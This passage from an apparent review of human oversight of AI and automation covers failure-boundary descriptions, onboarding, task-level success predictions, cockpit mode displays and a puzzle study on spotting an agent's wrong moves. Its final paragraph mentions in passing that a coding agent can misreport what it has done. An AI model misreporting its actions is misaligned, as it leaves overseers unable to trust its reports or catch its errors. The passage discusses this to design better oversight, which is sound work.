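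A good description of the failure boundary can be very valuable when the boundary is simple. In Bansal and colleagues' production-line game, it would spare workers the dozens of rounds it can take to learn when the machine fails. But if an update changes when the machine errs, a worker who keeps following the old rule can earn less than one who accepts everything. An outdated description can therefore be worse than none, which is a serious drawback when new models arrive every few months.

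Mozannar and colleagues have developed onboarding that chooses its lessons automatically. It finds groups of cases in which people misjudge the AI and teaches users about those groups, so they don't spend time on limits they would have guessed anyway. The lessons still work only if the failures have something recognisable in common.

Software could also predict success separately for each task, for example by using the general scales that rate a question on 18 demands. After an update, a developer could retest the model and issue new predictions. People would have the prediction before the work begins, when they are deciding whether to delegate it, and it wouldn't depend on the model's confidence score for its own answer. The research on these scales tested how well the predictions matched models' results, but not whether people who saw them would delegate more sensibly. The trials of confidence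 scores give reason to test this rather than assume it.

### Showing what the system is doing

By contrast, a cockpit mode label such as "vertical speed" helps pilots compare what the aircraft is going to do with what they want it to do. It doesn't indicate whether the autopilot is making a mistake.

*Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* (Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues, 2021) reviews 103 papers on displays that show which mode an automated system is in. Most of the displays use words, often with icons, but designers have no common vocabulary for the modes. Some add flashing lights, sounds, a vibrating seat or steering wheel, or a scent. In aviation, researchers have tried moving the mode labels to the panel where pilots select the modes. An experimental display called "Automation does what?" shows how the autopilot is behaving and leaves the mode labels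 on another screen.

The review describes existing displays as often simple and sometimes outdated, yet hard to extend without overloading the user. That fits the eye-tracking studies in which pilots did not look at the label after many of the mode changes, since another label would compete for the same attention. Nearly all the studies took place in simulators or laboratories, and the reviewers found only one long-term study of everyday use, which followed Tesla drivers for six months. There is therefore little evidence on whether people still look at these displays once they are used to them.

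The puzzle study directly tested the same idea with an AI agent. The agent's original messages were often vague, sometimes just repeating the person's own words, and participants accepted right and wrong moves equally often. When the messages also described the chosen piece precisely, participants accepted right moves 22 points more often than wrong ones, and they accepted almost as many right moves as before. A view of the board produced a gap of 35 points, nearly as large as the gap from descriptions with perfectly placed flags. Neither method required the agent to recognise its own mistakes, so both are attractive for systems that are often confidently wrong.

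The view of the board also made people accept fewer correct moves (65%, down from 79%). If an AI is nearly always right, those rejections could waste more effort than catching the extra errors would save. A description took less effort, adding only about five words to each message.

For a coding agent, the equivalent is a precise account of which files it will change and which it will delete. This has to come from a reliable record of the agent's actions, since an agent can misreport what it has done. The overseer also has to know what a right action looks like. Participants in the puzzle study could see the target pattern, but someone who asks an AI for a diagnosis or a proof usually doesn't know the right answer.
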